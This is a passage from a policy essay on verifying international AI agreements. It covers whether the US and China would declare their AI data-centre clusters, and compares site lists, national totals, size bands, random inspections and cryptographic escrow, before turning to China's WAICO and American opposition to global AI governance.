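A site-level declaration gives the recipient the location and size of each large cluster, which a saboteur also needs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, a theory that Hendrycks had set out earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The theory holds that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that a capable state would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, whether by quietly spoiling a training run or by striking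 the data centre.

If this is right, the objection is strongest for whichever country is ahead, currently the United States, because a rival would most want to stop that country's projects. But the theory can also support a register. A threat of sabotage deters only if each side can find the other's projects, and a government that feared a secret breakthrough would want to know where the large clusters were.

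Baker and colleagues answer this objection by citing the Cold War exchange of nuclear base locations, and add that deterrence and physical shielding would reduce the risk. They also write that knowing where clusters are could help with enforcement, and they include cyberattacks and military strikes among the possible responses to a serious violation. They hope the threat would never have to be carried out, but a government reading the whole paper could fairly conclude that the register might be used as a target list as a last resort.

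The nuclear precedent gives less support for declaring AI clusters than it seems to. Satellites could already see fixed missile silos, so the two sides gave away little by listing them. Both also kept nuclear-armed submarines at sea, so a strike on the listed bases wouldn't have disarmed either. Data centres are ordinary buildings full of fragile equipment, and no country has a hidden reserve of them comparable to those submarines. The exchange of nuclear data also depended on political relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine. If relations broke down after a state had declared its data centres, it could stop sending updates, but the other side would still know where they were because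 data centres don't move.

The objection is weak for the largest commercial sites, since anyone with satellite images can find them. It is stronger for smaller sites and for clusters that serve the military. Harack and colleagues similarly expect armed forces that consider chips crucial to their power to refuse to reveal where all their chips are, while businesses might tolerate disclosure. They also warn that even in peacetime a hacker could benefit from knowing where the relevant hardware is.

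Their list of good practice includes keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. They also describe specialised equipment that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without being able to locate them accurately. That might satisfy a military, but it would be quite different from a list of sites. Reporting only a national total is simpler, but harder to check.

### Company secrets and foreign inspectors

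Concern over trade secrets has helped to block verification before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking compliance. Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry. Another is that the great powers didn't think secret violations would threaten them much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel between the convention and the problems of verifying military AI.

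The parallel is closer for declarations of how compute is used than for a list of clusters. A list would reveal only who rents capacity from whom, which chips a company prefers and how fast it is growing. Baker and colleagues note that the methods they propose for protecting weights could also protect ownership declarations. They say leaks of trade secrets have mattered less in past negotiations than threats to national security. Huawei's trade secrets are hard to separate from national security, because a full count of its chips would also reveal China's progress in making them.

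A government may also object to inspectors because it sees foreign officials with a right to search its territory as an infringement of sovereignty, whatever they find. It may fear that inspections will be used for spying. In Iraq, the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off by going everywhere and reporting only whether the state was complying. This would work only if both sides trusted the monitor to report violations and to keep out the other side's spies. China would have reason to doubt that the monitor could keep out American spies, and the United States would probably have similar doubts about any body with Chinese staff.

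Washington and Moscow found a way around this in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments signed the treaty understanding that some violations could go undetected.

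Political upheaval can also change how much monitoring governments will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take the calculated risk of accepting intensive verification.

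A sensor might count a cluster's chips or measure its power use without connecting to its network. Harack and colleagues think it would take a few years of serious effort to build and install devices that could verify what data centres compute, and counting chips should be easier. But sensors can only monitor buildings that both sides know about, so they wouldn't help inspectors find undeclared clusters.

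## Would national totals be easier to accept than a list of sites?

A government unwilling to list its data centres could instead make an aggregate declaration, which gives the country's total computing capacity but no site addresses. This would probably be a smaller concession than a list of sites for the United States. It may not be for China, because outsiders have found its largest sites but can only guess at its total capacity.

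### An invented example

In this fictional example, State A has 6 million H100-equivalents at 40 sites and State B has 1.2 million at 25.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| National total (H100-equivalents) | 6,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Largest site | 1,200,000 | 480,000 |
| Medium sites | 9 of 300,000 each | 4 of 60,000 each |
| Small sites | 30 of 70,000 each | 20 of 24,000 each |
| Share of capacity at the five largest sites | 40% | 60% |

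If the two states exchange only totals, each learns that A has five times as much capacity as B, but not how the other has spread its chips. A could not rule out that B has put all 1.2 million of its chips in one place.

If they exchange site lists, A learns that its largest site is only 2.5 times the size of B's. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, A's largest site could perform about 9.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days and B's about 3.7 × 10²⁷. So B is much closer to A in the size of its largest possible training run than in total capacity. B might want to show this, or to hide it if it feared that A would respond by building faster.

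The comparison holds only if a training run has to stay at one site, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train a model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the national total sets the limit on a training run and A's lead is fivefold again. A rival could then learn most of what it wanted to know about training from the total, and the list would mainly add the sites' locations.

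Addresses matter most to a government planning sabotage or a strike. Destroying five sites in each state would remove 60% of B's capacity but only 40% of A's. A list would therefore expose the smaller and more concentrated state more, although satellites would already have found its biggest sites.

National totals reveal more when states declare them every year. Suppose state B declares 1.2 million chips one year and 1.8 million the next, and state A knows from customs records that B imported 200,000 in between. If B retired few chips, A can conclude that B made or smuggled about 400,000. Yearly totals from China would give Washington a good estimate of Chinese chip production. Beijing might well find that harder to accept than a list of its ten largest data centres.

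### Why nobody can audit a bare total

An inspector who has only a national total has no building to visit. The other government can compare the total with its own estimate, but that helps only if the estimate is good. ChinaTalk's range for China's total in April 2026 was 1.8 to 4.8 million. If Beijing had declared 2 million when the true total was 4 million, outsiders relying on that range would have had no grounds to object.

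Sales records offer a partial check, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could sample those of chipmakers and distributors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, according to the survey, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. In the invented example, a million H100-equivalents is a sixth of A's total but more than four-fifths of B's, so a check that is tolerable for A would reveal very little about B.

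A country also can't check a newly discovered site against a national total. Suppose A's satellites find a data centre in B that A didn't know about. B can say its total already included it, and A can't show otherwise. If B had submitted a list of sites and this one was missing, the discovery would be evidence of a violation.

### What random visits can catch

If countries declare a list of sites, inspectors can visit them and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version of this, in which inspectors also install cameras to make sure no chips leave. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, governments could start doing this almost immediately with current technology.

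Inspectors may not be able to visit every site, so they would have to choose some at random. If a state lists n sites, k of the entries are false, and inspectors visit m sites, the chance that they visit at least one false entry is

1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m sites out of n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every false entry. With 40 sites, 2 false entries and 10 visits, the first false entry escapes with probability 30/40 and the second then escapes with probability 29/39. Both escape about 56% of the time, so the inspectors have a 44% chance of finding at least one.

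To raise that chance to 90%, inspectors would have to visit 27 of the 40 sites. If they instead drew ten sites at random every year and the state never corrected its false entries, the chance would reach 83% after three years and 90% after four. Widespread lying is far easier to catch. If 20 of the 40 entries were false, ten visits would almost certainly find at least one.

The amount of computing power a few false entries could hide depends on which sites they describe. If A understated two of its small sites by half, it would hide 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of its total. It could hide far more at its largest site, but satellites would be watching that one. Inspectors might therefore always visit the biggest sites and choose others at random. The formula also assumes that inspectors would recognise a false entry, and that the state can't move chips in or out after learning which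 sites they will visit.

If a state leaves a site off its list, inspectors who visit only listed sites will never find it, however many visits they make. A state with something to hide therefore has little reason to write a false entry.

Inspectors need leads from other sources to find unlisted sites, and one source is electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines for such a load are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters and similar plants to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres. They think intelligence services could probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious, saying that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000, although the larger would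 be hard to conceal.

A government could hide a large AI cluster much more easily in an ordinary-looking industrial building than under the sea, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without drawing attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that this would be very hard because large runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance.

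Inspectors who have a lead also need the right to follow it up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to challenge inspections, which already exist under the ban on chemical weapons. The MIRI draft includes them and gives the host country 24 hours to open the site. But its US–China council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory.

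### Size bands

A state could report the size band each site falls in and keep the exact figure to itself. Suppose the bands run from 10,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, from 50,000 to 250,000, from 250,000 to a million, and above a million, and State B reports 20 sites in the lowest band, four in the next and one in the third. State A could work out that B's total lay between 650,000 and 3 million, a proportionally wider range than ChinaTalk's estimate for the real China. A rival would learn less about the total from bands this wide than it could without a treaty.

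Reporting in bands might suit Beijing, since the United States could no longer subtract one year's total from the next to work out what China's factories produce. The United States would still learn roughly how large China's biggest cluster was, and where it was if the bands came with addresses. But it couldn't see growth within a band, so China's largest site could double from 480,000 to 960,000 without any change to its entry.

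Wide bands are easier to check from outside. Analysts who guess the wrong type of chip can misjudge a site's capacity by a factor of two or more. If the top of a band were five times its bottom, most errors of that size would still leave the estimate in the right band, except at sites near an edge, so inspectors might not need to enter many buildings.

Nobody seems to have worked out a banded register for AI clusters in detail. Scher and colleagues want their register to list exact quantities and serial numbers. They come closest to bands in a sketch of steps that might lead up to their treaty, where countries beyond the first two would voluntarily report how many data centres they have above an agreed size. That count would be of little use to an attacker because it gives no addresses.

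### A high threshold

An agreement could also ask less of states by covering only the biggest sites. Scher and colleagues offer this as a variant of their own plan, in which states would declare every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and every one above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller ones to follow. They compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where governments couldn't reliably detect them. They also admit that a staged approach may give states more opportunity to hide chips and build secret data centres.

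With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, State A would declare ten sites and State B only one. Neither would reveal much, because a rival with satellites would already know of all eleven. But B would have much more undeclared capacity than A. Its 24 undeclared sites hold 720,000 H100-equivalents in total, 1.5 times as many as its declared site.

Whether this matters depends on how efficient distributed training becomes. Scher and Thiergart worry that many sites of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and they conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. MIRI's *Summary* adds that monitoring only large data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread the work over many small ones. If distributed training remains inefficient, a register of the largest sites would cover most of what could produce a leading model, but if it becomes routine, the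 register would miss the sites used by a state that wanted to evade it.

### A sealed list

A state can use cryptography to hand over a complete list that the other side can't read yet. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a system designed for North Korea. American negotiators wanted a full declaration of its nuclear sites, but North Korea feared that the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

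The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the message, or find two messages that produce the same string. By publishing the string, a state can therefore commit to the content of its declaration without revealing it.

Publishing one string for the whole list would force the state to reveal everything or nothing, so Philippe and colleagues split the list up. They lay a grid over the country with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile apart, which comes to 151,200 points for North Korea. For each point, the state writes an entry that either describes a site or says there is none. It hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting strings together in pairs until a single string remains, and publishes only that one.

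To open one entry, the state shows its text and the few intermediate strings that connect it to the published string. The other side can then confirm that the entry was there from the beginning, without learning anything about the other entries. Each entry contains a random number, because otherwise a rival could hash its own guesses about a site and look for a match. Entries can also have layers, so that a state could first reveal that a site exists and give its inventory only before a visit.

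The grid also helps with unlisted sites. If the United States suspected a place, it would give the coordinates and North Korea would open that entry. Inspectors could visit later if the site was listed, but North Korea would have to allow a special inspection at once if it wasn't. A state has good reason to write a complete list at the start, because someone may eventually name the coordinates of a site it left out. A site that nobody suspects would stay hidden, as it would under an ordinary list.

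For an American or Chinese register, the number of grid points would be no obstacle. At the same resolution, a rectangle around China has about eight million, which an ordinary computer can handle. Other features would need to change:

- The North Korean scheme assumes a freeze in which nothing moves between sites. AI clusters grow constantly, so each state would have to seal a new list at every update.
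- Pyongyang might prefer to open its sites in an order of its choosing, beginning with those already known. The 44% in the example above depends on a random draw, and a state that chose the order could leave its two false entries until last. Almost every grid point would be empty, so the state would also need to commit to a numbered list of its sites for inspectors to draw from.
- A rival allowed unlimited questions could ask about thousands of points and rebuild the list. A treaty would have to ration them, much as the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Each question would also show the host what its rival suspected.

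UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests a fair way to choose which sites to check. A state that had promised to keep some missile silos empty would declare them in cryptographically protected form. A public random number generator would then pick which ones to show, so neither side could steer the choice, and satellites would check them. Satellites can't count the chips inside a building, though, so someone would still have to go inside the data centres.

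Sealed lists could also make a national total possible to check. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to prove that a hidden stockpile obeys a treaty's limits. The same kind of proof could show that the sealed entries for a country's clusters add up to its published total. Inspectors could then open ten entries at random and count the chips at those sites. The other side would learn the total and ten addresses, so if relations broke down it would have ten addresses rather than 40. The proof would only show that the entries add up, and inspectors would still have to check whether they are true.

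These schemes come from nuclear arms control. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed an earlier version for warheads because most states were reluctant to declare even a baseline. Philippe and colleagues say their scheme would suit any agreement that requires states to share sensitive information. Baker and colleagues come closest to applying the idea to AI when they suggest shielding ownership declarations in the same way as weights.

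### A neutral custodian

The two governments could instead give their site lists to a neutral monitor of the kind that Coe and Vaynman suggest, which would report only whether each state was complying. The IAEA plays roughly this role, and Belfield models his International AI Agency on it. IAEA staff must keep what they learn confidential and face criminal penalties if they leak it.

The custodian would hold both countries' lists, so a spy on its staff or a successful hack could expose them together.

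Each government would also have to take the custodian's word about the other. Scher and colleagues reject this arrangement. Their technical body would pass all declarations, registers and inspection results to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so that each could reach its own verdict. This gives up most of the benefit of a neutral body, but it may be more realistic, since neither government is likely to stake its security on an official's assurance that the other's list is correct.

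The two countries might find a machine easier to trust than an official. Harack and colleagues want them to build a data centre that can run computations on confidential data, with hardware and code that both sides have verified. Their proposal concerns rules on AI development, but such a facility could also hold each country's sealed register of sites and answer narrow questions, such as whether a given address is listed. People would still need to visit the sites, because securing the computer doesn't ensure that the registers are accurate.

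### Totals first, sites later

The two countries could also declare national totals first and individual sites later. In a sketch that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical and don't recommend as a plan, the United States and China begin by tracking chips at home and making "limited declarations" of what they find. In a second stage, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. Checks on chip use and binding limits come later. Scher and colleagues don't say that the first declarations should be national totals, but totals would fit that stage.

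An early total has some value even though nobody can audit it at the time. If B declares 1.2 million now, its later site list has to add up to about that, allowing for growth, or B has to explain the difference. A government that expects to publish a list later has reason to be careful with its first total. It may also worry that an honest miscount in the first year will look like cheating in the third. The rules would have to let states correct an early figure without penalty, but a state that had lied could use the same provision to replace a false one.

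If each government sealed its full list of sites on the day it declared its first total, it would be harder to adjust the entries later, because they would be fixed before anyone knew which sites inspectors would pick. Without a sealed list, if talks stalled after the first stage, each government would have a total from the other that it could not test.

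## What has China said about international oversight of AI?

China has called for global rules on AI since 2023, and in 2026 it founded an international organisation to work on them. It strongly supports common rules and standards and, on certain conditions, supports an international body close to the United Nations. But in its main official statements, it has not offered to report its clusters to anyone abroad or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

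### Rules and standards

China's basic statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. China (2025) submitted the Initiative's text as its contribution on AI to a UN commission on science and technology, so it was still official policy two years later. The Initiative describes the risks of AI as hard to predict and urges governments to weigh development and security equally. It calls for testing based on risk levels and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

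That last request concerns how developers should build their systems, though an optimistic reader could see the beginnings of verification in it. The Initiative contains nothing about computing capacity or about one government reporting to another.

China's government said in 2023 that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi has repeated this several times in 2026. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he used the phrase at the White House in September, and describes it as a sign that he is somewhat open to setting boundaries, in contrast with President Donald Trump. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, he repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi may mean it seriously, but the phrase is poor evidence of a change in policy because his government had already said the same thing in 2023.

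China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The text, in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), encourages countries to build data centres and calls for unified standards for computing power. Any register of clusters would need similar standards, but the Plan's purpose is to help systems work together and to help poorer countries develop AI. It also supports sharing information about threats, which could help with incidents but wouldn't reveal how many chips a country has.

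China's domestic AI rules overlap with American ones. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, all collected in April 2024. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need for transparency. In both countries' documents, though, transparency mostly means telling users how an AI system works, so this agreement gives very little indication of whether either government would show the other its data centres.

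China has also been selective about which international texts it supports. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN in 2024, but did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit that year. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the separate company pledges at Seoul. None of these documents required states to declare their clusters, so China's decisions about them don't show how it would respond to such a requirement.

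### An organisation in Shanghai

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 it proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials said at the time that the UN should remain the "main channel" for governing AI and that WAICO would be a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*.

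Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. But Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system, and describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards.

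Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day. According to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, he presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South (mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and as "an important milestone in the history of AI development". The report mentions no offer to disclose computing capacity or admit inspectors. A short news report leaves a lot out, but an offer by Xi to open Chinese data centres would have been the main news of the day.

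Several accounts of the agreement describe what the organisation will do:

- The Chinese ministry's summary gives its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair.
- Klerk.ru's *Russia Becomes a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine.
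- Kazakhstan's explanation of the agreement, reported in Mail.ru's *Kazakhstan Becomes a Founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization*, adds common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, "exclusively" for civilian purposes.

None of the three mentions a duty to report or a right to inspect. Kazakhstan wrote its explanation for a public consultation on joining, where it would have been hard to omit a promise to admit foreign inspectors. The restriction to civilian purposes probably also excludes military clusters from the organisation's remit.

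WAICO may begin with more modest work. In 2025 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 9 November 2026 a ministry spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of countries in the Global South, according to Yicai's *China First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026).

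WAICO's membership would make it a poor choice to hold a US–China register. The United States is unlikely to send a list of its data centres to an organisation that is based in Shanghai and that it hasn't joined. No G7 country was among the first 29 signatories, which included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, according to the list in RIA Novosti's *Russia and China Create an Organization for Cooperation on AI* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

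WAICO could still be useful for a smaller register, though nobody appears to have proposed using it this way. Malaysia, home of the Johor clusters, is a founding member. If WAICO's members reported their clusters to it, the register could cover both China's own sites and many of the sites it rents.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), China's legislature, approved it on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. Russia's government has also accepted it. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but the Russian decree took effect on the same day, so the organisation may not fully exist yet.

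### Sovereignty and inspections

Chinese statements on AI regularly refer to national sovereignty, the principle that a state decides what happens on its own territory. The 2023 Initiative applies this principle to companies and governments that supply AI abroad, which should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It also states that nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. China was thinking mainly of foreign AI systems, and the Initiative does not mention foreign inspectors.

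China's proposal for WAICO would let each member develop AI in line with its own circumstances, according to Pandaily. WAICO also promises to follow the UN Charter, which protects the equality of states and bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Inspecting a Chinese data centre against Beijing's wishes would violate these principles as China understands them.

China's language about sovereignty wouldn't rule out inspections it had agreed to. States routinely limit their own freedom by treaty, and China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. So we can infer more from that language about the kind of inspection Beijing would reject than about whether it would accept any. Beijing would probably object to the majority voting on inspections in the If Anyone Builds It draft, and less to the MIRI draft, which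 gives China a veto.

The MIRI draft conflicts with another part of China's position, its insistence that developing countries have a proper say. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, says developing countries are seriously under-represented. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", and a council of two would be an extreme case of that. Beijing has been willing to negotiate with Washington alone on other matters, so it might be flexible here. But it would have to explain to its new partners in WAICO why the most important decisions about AI needed only two votes.

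Beijing also worries that foreigners might tamper with its equipment. American rules from January 2026 required some Nvidia chips sold to China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says this increased Chinese concern about tampering and hidden "backdoors". An inspector's request to attach a monitoring device to a Chinese cluster would probably raise the same concern, while a visit to count chips by eye might raise less.

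### Unequal access to computing power

China also often objects that a few countries, above all the United States, control the means of building AI. In the 2023 Initiative, it defends every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes using monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut off supplies. This refers mainly to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and named the chip shortage as an obstacle.

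The dispute has continued despite friendlier relations between the two presidents. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which affects Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as one side of a contest between a Chinese approach based on inclusive development and an American one based on export controls.

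This complaint could make Beijing either more or less willing to declare its largest clusters. A public register would document the inequality China objects to by showing most of the world's computing capacity in one country and almost none in most others. That could help China make its case to the Global South. But the register would also help Washington improve its export controls, which Beijing has no reason to want. China might also suspect that a register was the first step towards a cap. If a cap came while the United States was far ahead, it could lock in the American lead, which would conflict directly with an equal right to develop.

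A register that listed declared clusters without limiting them would meet part of this objection. Beijing could accept it and still build as much as it liked, though it might doubt that the register would stay free of limits.

### What the state can demand at home

The Chinese government would have to know what AI clusters are on its territory before it could declare them to an international body. It has several ways to find out, spread across different ministries.

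Energy approvals probably give the best coverage of data centre sites. China reviews the energy use of large investment projects, and rules issued in 2023 exempted only those expected to use less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent and less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That much electricity is about 570 kilowatts around the clock, enough to run about 580 H100s with cooling and other overheads included. Planning officials should therefore have a file on practically every data centre big enough to matter to a treaty. The files would show expected power use, though, which is only a rough guide to computing capacity unless officials also know which chips each site uses.

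China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses companies that run data centres for customers. With five other bodies, it set the 300-exaflop target for 2025, and it has since begun connecting public computing centres into a national network with standard identifiers for their resources. The network would give the state something like a register of public computing capacity, but not of companies' private clusters, which are the most likely to train a leading model.

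The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, knows more about models. Siddiqui and colleagues mention its registry of algorithms and contrast China's licensing of some AI systems with the American preference for prohibiting specific uses. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must explain the source, size and type of their training data when officials ask. The rules don't cover models that companies develop but never offer to the public. A declaration of use would have to include secret or unfinished training runs, so it would need new powers or a special order.

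A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse such an order. The government could also ask Chinese tenants about the clusters they rent in Malaysia or elsewhere, which the host country may know less about. The government could probably compile a list of China's largest clusters within months if the leadership wanted one.

The list could still contain mistakes. Local officials depend on investment and growth for promotion, and in the 2010s some in polluted provinces under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. They might be more tempted to exaggerate computing capacity, because the national government has been asking them for more of it. Companies that hold smuggled chips, however, have a motive to under-report. Even a declaration Beijing made in good faith could therefore overstate or understate China's capacity, and Washington might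 mistake the errors for lies.

### Who would have to agree

China has published no procedure for approving a declaration of clusters, so who would have a say has to be inferred from what each ministry does. The Foreign Ministry would negotiate the agreement, as it did for WAICO, but it doesn't have the data on the clusters. Most of that would have to come from the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that oversees the energy approvals. The Commerce Ministry would care about the effect on chip imports, and the Cyberspace Administration about data leaving the country.

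The Ministry of State Security and the armed forces would have the strongest reasons to object to declaring clusters. China's law on state secrets covers economic and scientific information as well as military plans, so officials could classify a list of clusters, and perhaps even a national total.

The National People's Congress Standing Committee would probably have to ratify a binding treaty, as it did the WAICO agreement, but it follows the Communist Party's leadership and would be very unlikely to block one. Xi and the few people around him would make the decision, so policy could change suddenly more easily than in a country with an independent legislature. For the same reason, a ministry's silence is weak evidence of what the leadership might accept in a bargain.

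### An opening, or a position that costs nothing?

The hopeful reading is that China has already accepted the principle that AI needs international governance, and has put money, diplomacy and Xi's reputation into an organisation for it. Verification would then be a matter for negotiation. Governments normally save concessions for negotiations instead of offering them in speeches, and American officials haven't publicly offered to declare their clusters either.

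On the sceptical reading, Beijing supports global governance because it gains standing with developing countries and puts pressure on American export controls without giving anything up. In three years, China has not added reporting or inspection to its official texts, though its diplomats have spent decades in arms control talks where verification is a standard term. The organisation China designed is meant for other work, and its new partners there have little reason to ask for inspections.

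The sceptics have the better explanation of the texts so far, but the texts are weak evidence for either reading, because a Chinese government prepared to declare its clusters would have written much the same thing as one that never would. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the first government had a 95% chance of talking about human control and the second a 90% chance, an observer who began at even odds and heard the phrase should move to only 51% in favour of the first. If the first had a 30% chance of publishing its computing capacity by chip type and the second a 3% chance, the same observer should move to 91% after seeing such a figure.

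A published breakdown like that would be strong evidence, because Beijing would have to give something up to release it. A WAICO rule requiring members, including China, to report their data-centre capacity every year would also be strong evidence. It would be a subtler sign if officials from the industry ministry, the planning agency or the armed forces began to join the diplomats at the talks, because Beijing would at least be discussing the matter with the people who hold the data and those most likely to object. A new national inventory of clusters would be more ambiguous, because the government might want one only to plan its electricity supply.

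The most informative test of China's interest would be a specific, reciprocal offer, such as each country declaring its ten largest sites. If China were interested, it would probably reply with conditions, such as access to chips or a higher threshold. If it changed the subject to development or called the offer interference, the case for doubting its interest would be much stronger, though a first refusal can also be a way to seek better terms. No American government appears to have made such an offer in public, and the offer would be credible only if the United States were prepared to declare its own ten largest sites.

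## What stands in the way in the United States?

An American offer to declare clusters would have to come from the president, who alone can negotiate with other governments. Donald Trump's administration has rejected international control of AI since its first weeks. If Trump made an offer anyway, he would have to choose a legal form for the commitment and obtain a list of clusters. The government doesn't seem to have such a list, because private companies own most of the clusters.

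### "Globalist regulation" and "joint guardrails"

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, although it was not binding and had no reporting requirements. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which describes AI as a race that the United States must win. The plan supports cooperation with friendly countries but objects that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome rules or let Chinese companies shape the standards.

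That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that he also called existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy or permanently cripple humanity, an "ideological fixation". An official who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to disclose anything to reduce it. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

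Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before he met Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Yet Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

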